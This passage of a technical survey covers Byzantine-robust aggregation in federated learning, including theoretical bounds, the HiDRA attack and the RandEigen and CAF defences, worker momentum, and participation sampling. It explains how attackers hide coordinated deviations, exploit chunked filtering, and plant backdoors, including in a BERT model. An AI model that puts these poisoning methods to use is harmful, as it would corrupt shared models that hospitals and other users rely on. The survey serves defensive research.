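Wang and colleagues also criticise centred clipping, which had done well in Karimireddy and colleagues' tests. A clipped update still pulls the result towards the attacker, even if the rule starts from the true honest average. They propose ignoring distant updates altogether, which removes the pull of obvious outliers. They calculate that clipping's bias, when all attackers pull in the same direction, is f/(n − 2f) times the honest variance, but every aggregator must risk exactly that error in some situation. A rule that ignores distant updates risks it when honest participants have unusual data, because it drops them.

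### The cost when nobody attacks

A robust aggregation rule can reduce accuracy even when there is no attack. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a digit recogniser with honest participants only. Each digit had about half as many images as the one before, making the most common about 500 times as frequent as the rarest, and they sorted the images by digit before dividing them among the participants. The plain mean reached 98.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 89.9 for Krum, 82.6 for the geometric median and 80.4 for the coordinate-wise median.

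These accuracies understate the damage because the test images had the same imbalance. According to Karimireddy and colleagues, the models had learned only the two or three most common digits. Such a model would score 20 to 30 per cent on a test with equal numbers of each digit. Sampling more data per round would not help, because each participant's data would still contain only one or two digits. Bucketing with s = 2 raised the accuracy of the coordinate-wise median to 95.6 per cent and that of the geometric median to 97.3 per cent.

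This loss follows from the definition of robustness. Suppose all 20 participants are honest, but the server uses an (f, κ)-robust aggregator built for four attackers (f = 4). Sixteen participants send 0 and four send 1. The aggregator has to output 0, since the four might be malicious, but the true average is 0.2. The squared error is 0.04 and the variance is 0.16, so κ is at least 0.25 even though nobody is attacking.

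In *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning*, Yang, Shi and Li (2025) proved that this worst-case error increases with the number of attackers an aggregator can tolerate. They also derived lower bounds on how fast gradient descent with such an aggregator can converge, and showed that these bounds cannot be improved. Robustness therefore hinders learning in every round, including those in which all participants are honest.

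The price depends on a guess, because the server does not know f. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, studied what happens if the guess f̂ is wrong. If f̂ is at least f, the aggregator's coefficient in the actual situation satisfies

κ ≥ f̂/(n − f − f̂).

The example with sixteen zeros and four ones is the case n = 20, f = 0 and f̂ = 4. For 20 participants, the lower limits are as follows.

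| Assumed attackers | None malicious | 2 malicious | 4 malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.13 | no general guarantee |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| 9 | 0.82 | 1 | 1.29 |

If the guess at the number of attackers is too low, the error may have no limit. A trimmed mean built for four attackers drops the four highest and four lowest values and averages the other twelve. If five attackers each send a million, one of those values remains and moves the average by about 83,000. Guessing too high does far less harm, so an operator in doubt should err on the high side, although Chen and colleagues advise keeping the excess small.

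The medians don't require a guess at the number of attackers, but their coefficients are high even when there are none. Chen and colleagues list the coefficients that Yang and colleagues obtained without attackers. For 20 participants, these are 0.25 for a trimmed mean built for four attackers, 0.82 for the coordinate-wise median and 1 for the geometric median. Wang and colleagues likewise report that their aggregator remains robust if it is always set for about half of the participants being malicious. The operator then doesn't have to guess, but the limits in the bottom row of the table apply.

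Chen and colleagues also showed that Krum with mixing has a coefficient of at most 84 times the lower limit. If an operator assumes four attackers, the coefficient could therefore be anywhere from 0.25 to 21, even when nobody is malicious. The formula shows how the coefficient grows with f̂, but an operator can't use it to predict how much accuracy a particular system will lose.

### Deriving heterogeneity from a statistical model

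All these results take G and B as given, although nobody who sets up a real system knows them. *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates heterogeneity from a model of how the data arise. In the linear case, each honest participant i has its own true parameters θᵢ*, and its outcomes are a linear function of its inputs with these parameters, plus noise. In every round, the participant computes its gradient from τ new examples.

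The variance of the honest gradients then has three parts. The first is the average squared difference between the participants' true parameters, which corresponds to G². The second grows with the gradient of the honest loss, as the B² term does, but its coefficient shrinks in proportion to 1/τ, ignoring logarithmic factors. The third comes from noise in the outcomes and also shrinks as τ grows. With enough examples per round, the second part becomes too small to prevent convergence for any fixed κ, and Toso and colleagues obtain convergence with any malicious fraction below one half.

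This does not refute the breakdown point of 1/(2 + B²), because the model excludes the differences in curvature that cause it. Toso and colleagues assume that every honest participant's inputs are uncorrelated and have the same spread in all directions. All honest losses then have the same curvature, apart from sampling error, and B is zero. In the rare disease example, by contrast, twelve hospitals have no data about one weight. Toso and colleagues suggest rescaling inputs that violate the assumption, but rescaling cannot create the missing variation. They also require new examples in every round, which are hard to provide for a hospital with a fixed archive of scans.

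Even in this favourable model, after many rounds with plenty of data, the bound on the squared gradient is still proportional to κ times the average squared difference between the participants' true parameters θᵢ*. With more data, we can estimate each participant's parameters more precisely, but we still can't tell which participants are honest.

*Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) removes this remaining error by not requiring participants to share one complete model. Participants jointly train a representation, the part of the network that turns an input into useful features, and each adds its own final layer. The server aggregates only the updates to the representation. If one representation suits everyone, honest participants no longer disagree about it once it is right, and the proven error bound shrinks towards zero with more rounds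 and data.

The approach depends mostly on the condition that one representation suits everyone. This is plausible for hospitals that use different thresholds for the same diagnosis, but less so if one hospital's scanner shows structures that the others cannot see. Toso and colleagues also assume that κ is below a certain value and that every honest participant's data cover all the features, which again excludes hospitals that have never seen a case of a particular disease. Within these limits the approach is promising, because attackers can no longer hide among honest differences in the final layers.

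### What a deployment could measure

Whether the lower bounds matter in practice depends on the size of G and B in real systems. Allouah and colleagues found tight values hard to determine even for a simple model of handwritten digits, and used rough estimates instead. They also gave each participant examples of only one digit, an extreme division that real data may not resemble.

A group of hospitals could measure G² and B² in a pilot project after auditing the participants. At many points during training, each hospital would compute the gradient on all its data, and the server would compare the variance of these gradients with the squared length of their average. Suppose the variance is 2 when the average gradient is close to zero and 10 when its squared length is 4, and the points in between lie on a straight line. Then G² and B² are both 2, at least along the path training took. With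 20 hospitals, no algorithm could use these numbers alone to guarantee a bounded error against more than four attackers.

This measurement is compatible with secure aggregation. The variance equals the average squared length of the gradients minus the squared length of their average, so the server needs only two sums and no individual gradient. But the measurement requires honest participants, because attackers could make heterogeneity look small by sending updates close to the average, or large by sending ones far from it.

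The same pilot could test how much accuracy is lost to robust aggregation when nobody attacks, by training once with the plain mean and once with a robust aggregator. It should report accuracy on rare conditions separately, since overall accuracy hid the loss of seven or eight digits in Karimireddy and colleagues' experiment. Models that the hospitals train alone would provide another baseline and an estimate of the hospitals' learning potential.

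For rare conditions, counting the hospitals that have relevant data may be more informative than estimating B. If only four of 20 hospitals have scans of a disease, four attackers among the other 16 can match them in number, whatever the remaining twelve send. An aggregator built to tolerate four attackers may also ignore the four hospitals with scans, even if everyone is honest.

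## Does limiting the distance of updates stop manipulation?

Most robust aggregators measure an update's distance from a reference and reject or shorten the update if it is too far away. Raynal and Troncoso argue that such a limit can't stop a determined attacker without also stopping honest participants from learning. They support this with a theorem about perfect detectors and experiments with imperfect ones.

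### What perfect detection would require

According to the theorem, if a participant can choose a distance Δ, a reference θ* and a threshold δ with which it wins the R-IND game every time (an advantage of 1), then its advantage in the L-EUF game is also 1 for every ε. This means that it can produce the best possible model from its own data, so it has nothing to learn from others. Raynal and Troncoso conclude that nobody can be safe from manipulation and still gain from collaborating.

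Their proof is a sketch:

1. A participant that separates malicious from benign updates perfectly also has the knowledge to separate updates that help learning from updates that hinder it.
2. It can therefore search the updates within distance δ of θ* until it finds helpful ones.
3. With these it builds a model with the lowest possible loss, and so wins L-EUF for ε = 0.
4. A larger ε only makes the game easier, so it wins for every ε.

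An update that leaves the model unchanged is neither harmful nor useful, so a participant might identify every harmful update and still be unable to pick out the useful ones. The sketch does not distinguish between these two skills.

The knowledge may also come from other participants. Suppose a server has no data, and all honest participants compute exact gradients on copies of the same dataset. If they are in the majority, the server can use the most common update as its reference and reject all others. Every update it accepts is identical to the honest one, so it is harmless no matter who sent it. This server detects every harmful update, yet it could not train a model alone. The example is artificial, since participants with identical data have little reason to collaborate, but it shows that the proof must also assume that the participant computes its reference from its own data.

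Raynal and Troncoso concede that the search is inefficient. With only two candidate values for each of 1,000 weights, there are about 10³⁰¹ combinations to try. Digital signatures are secure because a similar search takes too long. Anyone can check whether a signature is valid, so an unlimited search would eventually forge one, but nobody can do so in a reasonable time. Similarly, a hospital that could learn alone only after a search this long would still have good reason to collaborate.

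The sketch doesn't depend on distance, so if it worked, it would apply to any perfect detector. With straight-line distance, perfect detection is probably impossible however much a participant knows. In images of handwritten digits, for example, the corner pixels are always black. A weight that multiplies such a pixel can change by 1,000 without affecting any answer, while a much smaller change to other weights can ruin the model, so no single radius around a reference separates harmless updates from harmful ones. This supports Raynal and Troncoso's view that distance is a poor measure of malice, but it also means that few participants, if any, meet the theorem's condition.

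The theorem implies nothing about a participant whose advantage is 0.99. For that case, Raynal and Troncoso argue that if any malicious update can pass, a strategic attacker will find it. That is true, but how much harm the attacker can do depends on which updates can pass.

### How far small steps can carry a model

If every accepted update is shorter than δ, then τ updates can move the model by up to δ·τ. An attacker that wants to shift the model by a distance of 50 needs at least 100 rounds if δ is 0.5, and at least 10 if δ is 5. If training ends sooner, the attacker can choose a target closer to the current model.

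The same limit applies to honest participants. If the best model is a distance of 50 from the starting point and training lasts 50 rounds, they can cover at most half that distance with a threshold δ of 0.5. Raising δ speeds up both learning and attacks, and Raynal and Troncoso conclude that no value of δ permits learning while keeping the finished model safe.

This calculation assumes that honest participants' updates don't counteract the attackers' updates. Suppose 18 honest participants and two attackers train a single weight w whose best value is 0. Each honest participant sends −w, the attackers always send 1, and the server clips updates to a length of 1 and adds their average to the weight. That average is (2 − 18w)/20, which is zero when w = 1/9. The weight settles there, although δ·τ would allow a shift of 500 after 500 rounds.

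The result is different for a weight that doesn't affect any honest participant's loss. The honest participants send 0, the attackers add 0.1 in every round, and after 500 rounds the weight has moved by 50. So the δ·τ argument is weak for attacks that raise the honest participants' loss and much stronger for backdoors, whose triggers never appear in honest data. A coordinate-wise median, however, would leave this weight at 0, because 18 of the 20 values are 0.

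### The experiments

Raynal and Troncoso tested self-centred clipping, Multi-Krum and RoFL on MNIST, training for 50 epochs with 18 honest participants and two attackers. The attackers tried to cancel everyone else's contributions and push the model towards one whose weights are all zero, which gives the same answer for every image.

When participants held different kinds of digits, they failed to learn with any of the three aggregators, and their models moved towards the attackers' target. With Multi-Krum, the distance to the target fell almost to zero. When all participants had similar data, they learned, but their models still drifted towards the target, though more slowly.

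The settings may have favoured the attackers. Raynal and Troncoso had Multi-Krum average (n + 3)/2 of the updates, or about 11 or 12 out of 20, which is the setting for eight or nine attackers, although only two were present. The formula of Bareilles and colleagues gives an upper bound on κ* of 17 when the rule is set for eight attackers and 32 for nine, compared with 2.6 for two.

They then varied the threshold of self-centred clipping.

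| Threshold δ | Learning without an attack | Effect of the attack in 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Accuracy does not rise | Models move very slowly towards the target |
| 1 | Accuracy rises but stays below its best | Models move part of the way |
| 5 | Accuracy rises quickly | Attackers gain almost full control |

They predicted this pattern, but the top row is puzzling because self-centred clipping limits only what a participant takes from its neighbours, not its own training. Twenty participants sharing MNIST's 60,000 training images have about 3,000 each, enough to train a fair digit recogniser alone, so something besides the threshold may have held back learning. For δ = 1, Raynal and Troncoso judge that the attackers had enough influence to plant a backdoor, but the experiment measured distance to the all-zero model, not whether a backdoor worked.

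Participants can also recompute the threshold δ in each round from the average squared distance between their own update and their neighbours' updates. Attackers can then raise δ by sending updates that push the participants apart. Doing so almost tripled its average value, which, according to Raynal and Troncoso, triples the speed of any attack that follows. (f, κ)-robustness avoids part of this problem because its limit depends only on the variance of honest updates. In a network without a server, however, attackers can increase that variance too by driving honest models apart.

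Two further experiments followed published proposals for medicine and driving. In the medical one, ten participants, two of them malicious, shared 614 patient records and trained a model to predict diabetes. Under attack, the models trained with each of the three aggregators predicted "no diabetes" for every patient, so their error rate settled at 32 per cent, the share of patients who had the disease. This equalled the best result in the original proposal, so the attack would appear to have failed if judged by error rate alone.

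The experiment is a good warning against judging a medical model by its error rate, but it is weaker evidence about the attack. If the best published model did no better than one that never predicts diabetes, an attacker had little accuracy to destroy. Measuring the attack's effect would require comparing the attacked models' predictions with those of the same models trained without an attack.

In the driving experiment, 11 vehicles, one of them malicious, trained a model to predict the steering angle from a photograph of the road. The typical error stayed near 0.25, compared with 0.107 in the original work. With Multi-Krum and RoFL the model always steered straight ahead, and with self-centred clipping it turned far too little. Shorter training may explain part of the gap, since Raynal and Troncoso ran 300 epochs and the original work ran 3,000. But always steering straight ahead means predicting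 an angle of zero for every photograph, which is consistent with the attacker's target of all-zero weights.

All these tests used aggregators in their basic form, without nearest-neighbour mixing or worker momentum, the running average of gradients that Karimireddy and colleagues recommend. Raynal and Troncoso expect that someone could design a successful attack on any distance-based aggregator, but three examples don't establish this.

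### A limit on damage instead of a filter

Researchers who define robustness as closeness tolerate imperfect detection. In *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025) accept that attackers can always place their updates so close to honest ones that no statistical test can tell them apart. A filter will then keep some malicious updates and drop some honest ones, but this does little damage if the average of the remaining updates stays close to the honest average.

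The theorem about perfect detection doesn't apply to this position, because an (f, κ)-robust aggregator may accept a malicious update in every round and still keep its error within the permitted limit. Whether this protects anyone depends on the size of the permitted error and what an attacker can do with it.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that limiting the error is not a complete defence, because an attack might shift the model very little in each step and still succeed. They leave such attacks to future work. Designers of these aggregators therefore share Raynal and Troncoso's main worry, at least for backdoors.

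### Why the number of weights matters

The size of the permitted error became a concern in 2018, when *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* showed that training can converge to a useless model. As in the earlier example with a million weights, an attacker can concentrate all the permitted distance in one weight. The room for manipulating that weight grows in proportion to √d, where d is the number of weights.

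The same paper introduced Bulyan, which combines a Krum-like selection of updates with a form of trimmed mean for each weight. The trimming reduces how far an attacker can shift any single weight from the order of √d to the order of 1/√d. However, Bulyan needs at least 4f + 3 participants to tolerate f attackers, so a group of 20 can tolerate at most four.

A year later, *A Little Is Enough* (2019) described an attack that gets past Bulyan as well as Krum. Honest updates naturally differ from their mean in every weight, and the attack exploits this variation. The attackers also stay close to the mean in each weight, but they coordinate their deviations. If each of a million weights shifts by only 0.001, the model as a whole moves by a distance of 1.

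Coordinated deviations increase the variance of the updates. Suppose a fraction ε of the updates is malicious and moves the average by b in some direction. These updates must then lie about b/ε away from the others in that direction, which adds about ε · (b/ε)² = b²/ε to the variance there. With 10 per cent of the updates malicious, shifting the average by 1 adds about 10. A server can keep b small in every direction at once by repeatedly finding the direction with the largest variance and removing the updates furthest out along it.

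Aggregators of this kind are called strong. Their error is at most a constant times √λ, where λ is the largest variance of the honest updates in any single direction. For weak aggregators, such as the medians and the trimmed mean, the limit on the error depends on the total variance over all directions, which the literature usually describes as up to d times larger than λ.

The difference is modest in a small group. The updates of n − f honest participants can differ from their average in at most n − f − 1 independent directions, however many weights the model has, so the total variance is at most n − f − 1 times λ. With 20 hospitals, four of them malicious, a strong aggregator's limit on the distance is at most √15 (about 3.9) times tighter than that of a weak aggregator with the same constant.

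### An attack on strong aggregators and what followed

*Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* (Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena, 2023) cast doubt on strong aggregators, which had seemed to solve the problem, by examining how people run them. Calculating the direction with the largest variance exactly takes about 150 seconds for 10,000 weights, and the time grows with the cube of the number of weights, so a million weights would take nearly five years. Existing implementations therefore split each update into chunks of 1,000 weights and filter each chunk separately.

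The attack, HiDRA, exploits this shortcut. A strong aggregator tolerates a small error in each chunk, and the errors in different chunks add up. A model with 320,000 weights has 320 chunks, so the total error can be about 18 (√320) times the error in one chunk. The attack also relies on a fixed filtering threshold, which has to be well above the honest variance or the filter would remove too many honest updates. The attackers stay just below this threshold and use the permitted error to cancel the signal the model needs to learn.

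Choudhary and colleagues tested this with 100 participants who all had similar data, 20 of whom were malicious. With a strong aggregator called Filtering, the attack reduced accuracy on MNIST from 94 to 7 per cent. Accuracy fell by 70 percentage points on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, and by 62 points on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10. Earlier attacks had reduced accuracy by less than five points in the same setting. When the attackers saw only their own data, the losses on the three datasets were 86, 65 and 26 points respectively. The measured error matched the theoretical prediction almost exactly, which is strong evidence that the theory correctly identifies the cause.

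They argued that the bottleneck was fundamental, because for some sets of updates an efficient strong aggregator would also provide an efficient way to find the direction with the largest variance. But they also cited approximate methods whose running time grows with n²d instead of d³. With n = 100 participants and d = 320,000 weights, n²d is about ten million times smaller than d³. For groups of this size, the weakness was in the implementations rather than the idea of a strong aggregator.

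Lee and colleagues published the repair, RandEigen, in 2025, and two members of the same team helped develop it. RandEigen randomly projects each update onto far fewer dimensions, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of d. This nearly preserves distances, so the server can estimate the direction with the largest variance without splitting the updates. RandEigen also has no fixed threshold for attackers to target. It stops filtering when the largest variance no longer changes between passes.

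The table shows percentage accuracy under HiDRA when 20 per cent of participants are malicious. No-Regret is another strong aggregator that works in chunks. The last row is for BERT, a language model used here to judge whether film reviews are positive.

| Task | Filtering | No-Regret | RandEigen |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 9.8 | 10.0 | 93.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10.1 | 10.5 | 76.8 |
| Film reviews | 43.7 | 47.1 | 92.7 |

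Without an attack, RandEigen reduced accuracy by less than two points, and on the image tasks it took two to three seconds per round, compared with more than 30 for the older methods. *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (2025) has since used RandEigen as the aggregator in its ActiveFL system.

RandEigen's guarantee is much weaker than these results. It applies only when at most one twelfth of participants are malicious, and it bounds only the expected error. The constant in the bound is √20 · (2/ε + 2), where ε is the malicious fraction. This is 121 when 8 per cent of participants are malicious and 903 when only 1 per cent are. Fewer attackers should not make an aggregator less safe, so the bound is probably loose.

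A second strong aggregator from 2025 has a far better constant. In *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants*, Allouah and colleagues proposed the covariance-bound agnostic filter (CAF). It gradually lowers the weight of updates that lie far out in the direction with the largest variance, and finally returns the weighted average for which that variance was smallest. It needs to know only an upper limit on the number of attackers, and its guarantee holds for any f < n/2 without assumptions about the honest updates:

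‖A − avg(S)‖² ≤ (6f/(n − f)) · (1 + f/(n − 2f))² · λ.

The factor in front of λ is exactly the one that the trimmed mean has in front of the total variance.

Suppose again that the model has a million weights and honest updates have a total variance of 1. Suppose also that eight of 100 participants are malicious. If honest updates vary independently in each weight, √λ is about 0.1. The proven limits on the error are as follows.

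| Aggregator | Largest error the proof allows |
|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 0.79 |
| CAF | 0.08 |
| RandEigen (expected error) | 13 |

CAF's limit is almost ten times tighter than the trimmed mean's. But if an error of 0.08 were concentrated in one weight, it would still be 80 times that weight's normal variation. RandEigen's limit is looser than the trimmed mean's, despite its success against HiDRA.

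Allouah and colleagues also tested a faster version of CAF that approximates the direction with the largest variance. With five attackers among 15 participants on MNIST, and three among 13 on Fashion-MNIST, it reached about 90 per cent accuracy when attackers trained on swapped labels. The medians and the trimmed mean reached little more than 50 per cent at best. These runs included random noise to protect privacy, which spreads evenly over all directions, and a strong aggregator has its greatest advantage under such noise. The tests did not include HiDRA, although CAF doesn't have the chunks or the fixed threshold that HiDRA exploits.

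Analysing the directions of updates helps only if malicious updates stand out in some direction. *SpectralKrum* (Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) combined this analysis with Krum's comparison of neighbours. It was tested against seven attacks on CIFAR-10, with very different data for each participant. It competed well with eight other defences when attackers pushed in a particular direction. It had little advantage when attackers trained on swapped labels or kept their updates within the range of the honest ones, because malicious and honest updates then had similar directions.

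Random projection can't make up for a weak aggregator. *Dimensionality Reduction for Robust Federated Learning* (2026) used it to speed up several existing distance-based rules and found that the faster versions followed the same pattern of accuracy as the originals. They were as robust as the originals and had the same limits when 30 per cent of participants were malicious.

### An experiment that could decide

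The two schools disagree about whether any setting of a distance-based aggregator lets participants gain from collaborating while keeping harm small. Existing experiments don't settle this. Raynal and Troncoso used weak aggregators and measured backdoors only indirectly. Lee and colleagues measured backdoors directly and used a strong aggregator, RandEigen, which cut a backdoor's success rate from 100 to 6.6 per cent in the film review task. But the backdoor's designers did not have a strong aggregator in mind.

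A better test would let one team choose the defence, for example CAF with worker momentum, and give a second team full knowledge of it. With 20 participants, two of them malicious, the second team would try to cause whatever harm it could, including backdoors and errors on rare cases. Both teams would agree beforehand on how to measure harm and how much is acceptable. For each setting of the aggregator, the experiment would record

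- the gain, meaning how much better the collaborative model is than the participants' own models when nobody attacks;
- the harm, meaning the worst result that the attackers achieve compared with a run of the same length without them.

If Raynal and Troncoso are right, harm should be acceptably low only at settings where almost no gain remains. The closeness school would expect some settings to give a clear gain with little harm, at least when attackers are few and honest data are similar. Repeating the test with increasingly varied data would show how quickly those settings disappear.

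A successful attack would show that limiting distance doesn't stop manipulation of the tested aggregator, but a failed one might only mean that the attack was too weak. The result may also depend on the type of harm. A limit on distance has a good chance of containing attacks that honest participants' updates counteract, but for backdoors whose trigger no honest participant has seen, Raynal and Troncoso's prediction seems more likely to be right.

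## Do guarantees for one round hold over a whole training run?

A robust aggregator limits the error in each round, but a push of 0.1 in every round can still move a weight far if nothing pulls it back. Such a push can be hard to detect because honest updates are noisy. Suppose 20 honest participants send updates for this weight that vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1. The noise in their average has a standard deviation of about 0.22 per round, more than twice the push. After 400 rounds, the push has moved the weight by 40, while the noise has typically moved it by only about 4.5 because most of the random errors cancel.

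Usually the honest gradient pulls the weight back and stops the drift. If the loss has curvature μ, a steady bias of b holds the weight b/μ away from its best value and raises the loss by b²/(2μ). *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (Dorfman, Yehya and Levy, 2024) puts the bias that attackers can hide in honest noise at the order of σ · √(f/n) per round, where σ² is the variance of a single honest gradient. The excess loss is then of the order of (f/n) · σ²/μ, however long training lasts. This noise exists even if all participants draw their data from the same source, because each computes its gradient on a small random batch of examples.

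### Why it matters who sent what

In *Learning from History*, Karimireddy and colleagues proved that a large class of methods cannot avoid this error. A method is permutation-invariant if its result stays the same when someone shuffles the updates within each round before the server receives them. Krum, the medians and the trimmed mean all have this property. So does centred clipping on its own, because the previous round's output, from which it starts, contains no record of who sent what. For every permutation-invariant method and every number of rounds T, there is a training problem on which

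E[ℓ(w_T)] − min ℓ ≥ C · (f/n) · σ²/μ.

Here ℓ is the honest loss, w_T is the weights after T rounds, μ is the minimum upward curvature of ℓ, and C is a positive constant. The theorem requires f to be at least 4(1 + ln T), or at least 29 attackers for 500 rounds.

Like the argument about heterogeneity, the proof compares two situations that look the same to the server. This version has 20 participants, a single weight w and μ = 1:

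- Everyone is honest. In each round, each participant sends w − 25 with a probability of 4 per cent and w otherwise. The expected gradient is w − 1, so the best weight is 1.
- Four participants are malicious. The 16 honest ones always send w, so the best weight is 0. In each round the attackers draw at random how many of 20 honest participants would have sent w − 25 in the all-honest situation, and that many of them send it.

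The server receives the same lists of numbers in both situations unless the random draw requires more than four large values in one round. There is a 62 per cent probability that this never happens in 500 rounds. In that case, the best compromise is w = 0.5, which leaves an excess loss of 0.125 in both situations. So the problem also affects groups too small to meet the theorem's condition.

A server that records who sends large values in each round can easily tell an attack from honest participation. If everyone is honest, each participant sends a large value in about 20 of the 500 rounds. Under attack, four participants each send one in about 100 rounds, and the others never do.

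### Worker momentum

Karimireddy and colleagues use this difference without asking the server to keep records. A round of their method has four steps:

1. The server sends out the current weights.
2. Each honest participant i computes a gradient g on a small batch and updates its running average, mᵢ ← (1 − β) · g + β · mᵢ.
3. It sends mᵢ to the server instead of g.
4. The server combines the running averages with a robust aggregator and moves the weights against the result.

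The number β, between 0 and 1, sets the length of the memory, which is roughly the last 1/(1 − β) gradients. The variance of the noise falls to about 5 per cent of σ² with β = 0.9, a memory of about ten rounds, and to 0.5 per cent with β = 0.99, a memory of about 100. Attackers don't have to average anything, but they now have to hide among honest vectors that lie much closer together. Averaging does not shrink a steady bias, so in the example the honest running averages stay at w, while those of four attackers who keep imitating the noise would settle around w − 5.

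Centred clipping is a good aggregator for this method because running averages change slowly. The previous output is therefore a good starting point, and one clipping step per round is enough. From a poor starting point, the proof requires many clipping steps. Each step multiplies the bound on the initial squared error by 9.7 · f/n. This factor is 0.097 if 1 per cent of participants are malicious and 0.97 if 10 per cent are.

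Participants could also reduce noise by using larger batches, but Dorfman and colleagues calculate that the batch size would have to grow in proportion to T. Over 1,000 rounds, each participant would need to compute on the order of a million gradients instead of a thousand. Momentum needs no extra gradients, but it reuses gradients computed at earlier weights, so a longer memory requires shorter steps. In the convergence theorem, both 1 − β and the step length shrink in proportion to 1/√T.

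With these settings, training converges at the rate given earlier for participants with a common data source, which is proportional to √((1 + f)/(nT)). Training with five attackers therefore needs about six times as many rounds as training with none. If participants' data differ, the unavoidable error from heterogeneity remains, because averaging over time removes noise but not lasting differences between participants.

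Karimireddy and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 colour photographs with 25 participants, five of them malicious. Without momentum, every robust aggregator they tried, including centred clipping, lost a lot of accuracy to the attack from *A Little Is Enough*. Momentum generally improved all of them, and centred clipping came very close to the accuracy of training without attackers. For inner-product manipulation, another attack that hides in the noise, they raised the number of attackers to 11. The proof for centred clipping covers malicious shares only up to 10 per cent, so it does not guarantee these successes at 20 and 44 per cent. Other researchers later designed an attack specifically against centred clipping.

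### When the malicious participants change

Momentum works because the same participants are malicious throughout. If the attacker in the example could pick four new participants every round, the large values would come from all 20 in turn, exactly as if everyone were honest, and records of who sent what would be useless. Karimireddy and colleagues conclude that in this case the lower bound applies to every algorithm and convergence is impossible.

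The analysis can count a participant that turns malicious halfway through training as malicious from the start, because Byzantine participants may behave honestly for any length of time. The guarantee lapses only if the total number of participants that are ever malicious during the run exceeds f.

An attacker can easily exceed that number by using fake identities. If the attacker can open accounts freely, they can appear under a new name in every round and never build up a record. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants in advance, perhaps with identification. This is simple for 20 hospitals but much harder for an app with open sign-up. Registration also can't stop an attacker from breaking into one registered device after another.

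Dorfman and colleagues show that the impossibility depends on how much honest participants compute between changes. The lower bound assumes one noisy gradient per participant and round. In their method, participants sometimes compute many gradients at the same weights within a round, which reduces the noise without any memory of earlier rounds. The server draws a random number J, which is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and so on. Each participant then computes 2ᴶ gradients. Let A(k) be the robust aggregate when every participant averages k gradients. The server uses

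A(1) + 2ᴶ · (A(2ᴶ) − A(2ᴶ⁻¹)),

or only A(1) if 2ᴶ is larger than T. Large values of J are rare, but the factor 2ᴶ makes up for this. On average, the corrections add up to the difference between A(1) and the aggregate for the largest permitted batch. With 1,000 rounds that batch has 512 gradients, yet a participant computes only about nine per round on average.

If the set of malicious participants changes only between rounds, this method converges at nearly the usual rate however often the set changes. If the set also changes while participants are computing gradients for a round, an additional filter preserves that rate as long as this happens in no more than about √T of the T rounds. A tailored attack with a similar number of changes can defeat worker momentum. The method's guarantees assume that all honest participants draw from the same data source, and the filter also needs a strict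 limit on the noise of every gradient.

In an experiment with handwritten digits, an attacker controlled eight of the 17 participants and chose a new set of eight at regular intervals. Momentum with β = 0.99 failed when the set changed every 100 rounds, while β = 0.9 still worked well with changes every 20 rounds. The new method, which has no memory, stayed stable even with changes every five rounds. A long memory protects against a fixed group of attackers, but after the group changes, it still contains the former attackers' updates. However, in one test on CIFAR-10 with few attackers at a time, momentum with β = 0.9 slightly outperformed the new method.

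### When attendance changes

Even if the same participants are malicious throughout, their share varies from round to round when only some participants take part. Maric and Abbas (2026), in *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning*, calculate how often it exceeds an aggregator's limit. If the server draws k of n participants at random, the probability that exactly i of them are malicious is

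C(f, i) · C(n − f, k − i) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a.

Suppose 20 of 100 participants are malicious and the server draws ten at random each round. On average two of the ten are malicious, which most robust aggregators can handle. But in about 2.5 per cent of rounds at least five are malicious, and no aggregator can give a guarantee without an honest majority. If the draws are independent, the probability of at least one such round in 100 is 1 − (1 − 0.0255)¹⁰⁰, or about 92 per cent.

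| Malicious among the ten | Consequence | Share of rounds | At least once in 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | Krum's condition fails | 11% | almost certain |
| 5 or more | No honest majority | 2.5% | 92% |
| 6 or more | Malicious majority | 0.4% | 33% |

An attacker needs to control about 70 participants to be nearly certain of getting four of them into a particular round, but far fewer if the attacker can wait for a favourable round.

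Attackers may also choose when to take part. If the 20 malicious participants are always available and the 80 honest ones are available only 10 per cent of the time, a round will have on average about 20 malicious and eight honest participants, making 71 per cent of them malicious. Requiring registration doesn't prevent this, because they are all registered.

Maric and Abbas stress that a broken assumption does not always ruin the model. A malicious majority can set a median to any value, but the attackers may not use this power fully, and later honest rounds may repair the damage. In their simulation, 15 per cent of 200 participants were malicious and sent updates with the sign reversed, and the server used the coordinate-wise median. With 30 per cent attendance, the squared error of the weights fell below 0.001 within 300 rounds. With 3 per cent attendance, an average of six participants,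 training did not collapse, but the error levelled off at about 0.01. They count a round as exposed when at least 33 per cent of those present are malicious, which happened in roughly a fifth of rounds at this lower attendance. The median tolerates any malicious share below one half, so many exposed rounds did not break its guarantee.

Skipping rounds with fewer than eight participants removed the visible damage in this simulation but slowed training. Collecting updates over several rounds until eight had arrived restored most of the speed. Some risk remains with a minimum of eight, because if the eight are a random draw from this population, about 2 per cent of rounds still lack an honest majority.

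### Restoring the guarantee

The most direct remedy is to draw more participants in each round. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for how many the server must draw to keep an honest majority in every round with a chosen probability. With 150 participants, 15 of them malicious, drawing 26 per round is enough for a 99 per cent probability over 500 rounds. The required number grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so it is 29 for 1,500 rounds. In an experiment with 30 malicious participants out of 150, training failed when the server drew fewer than 30 per round.

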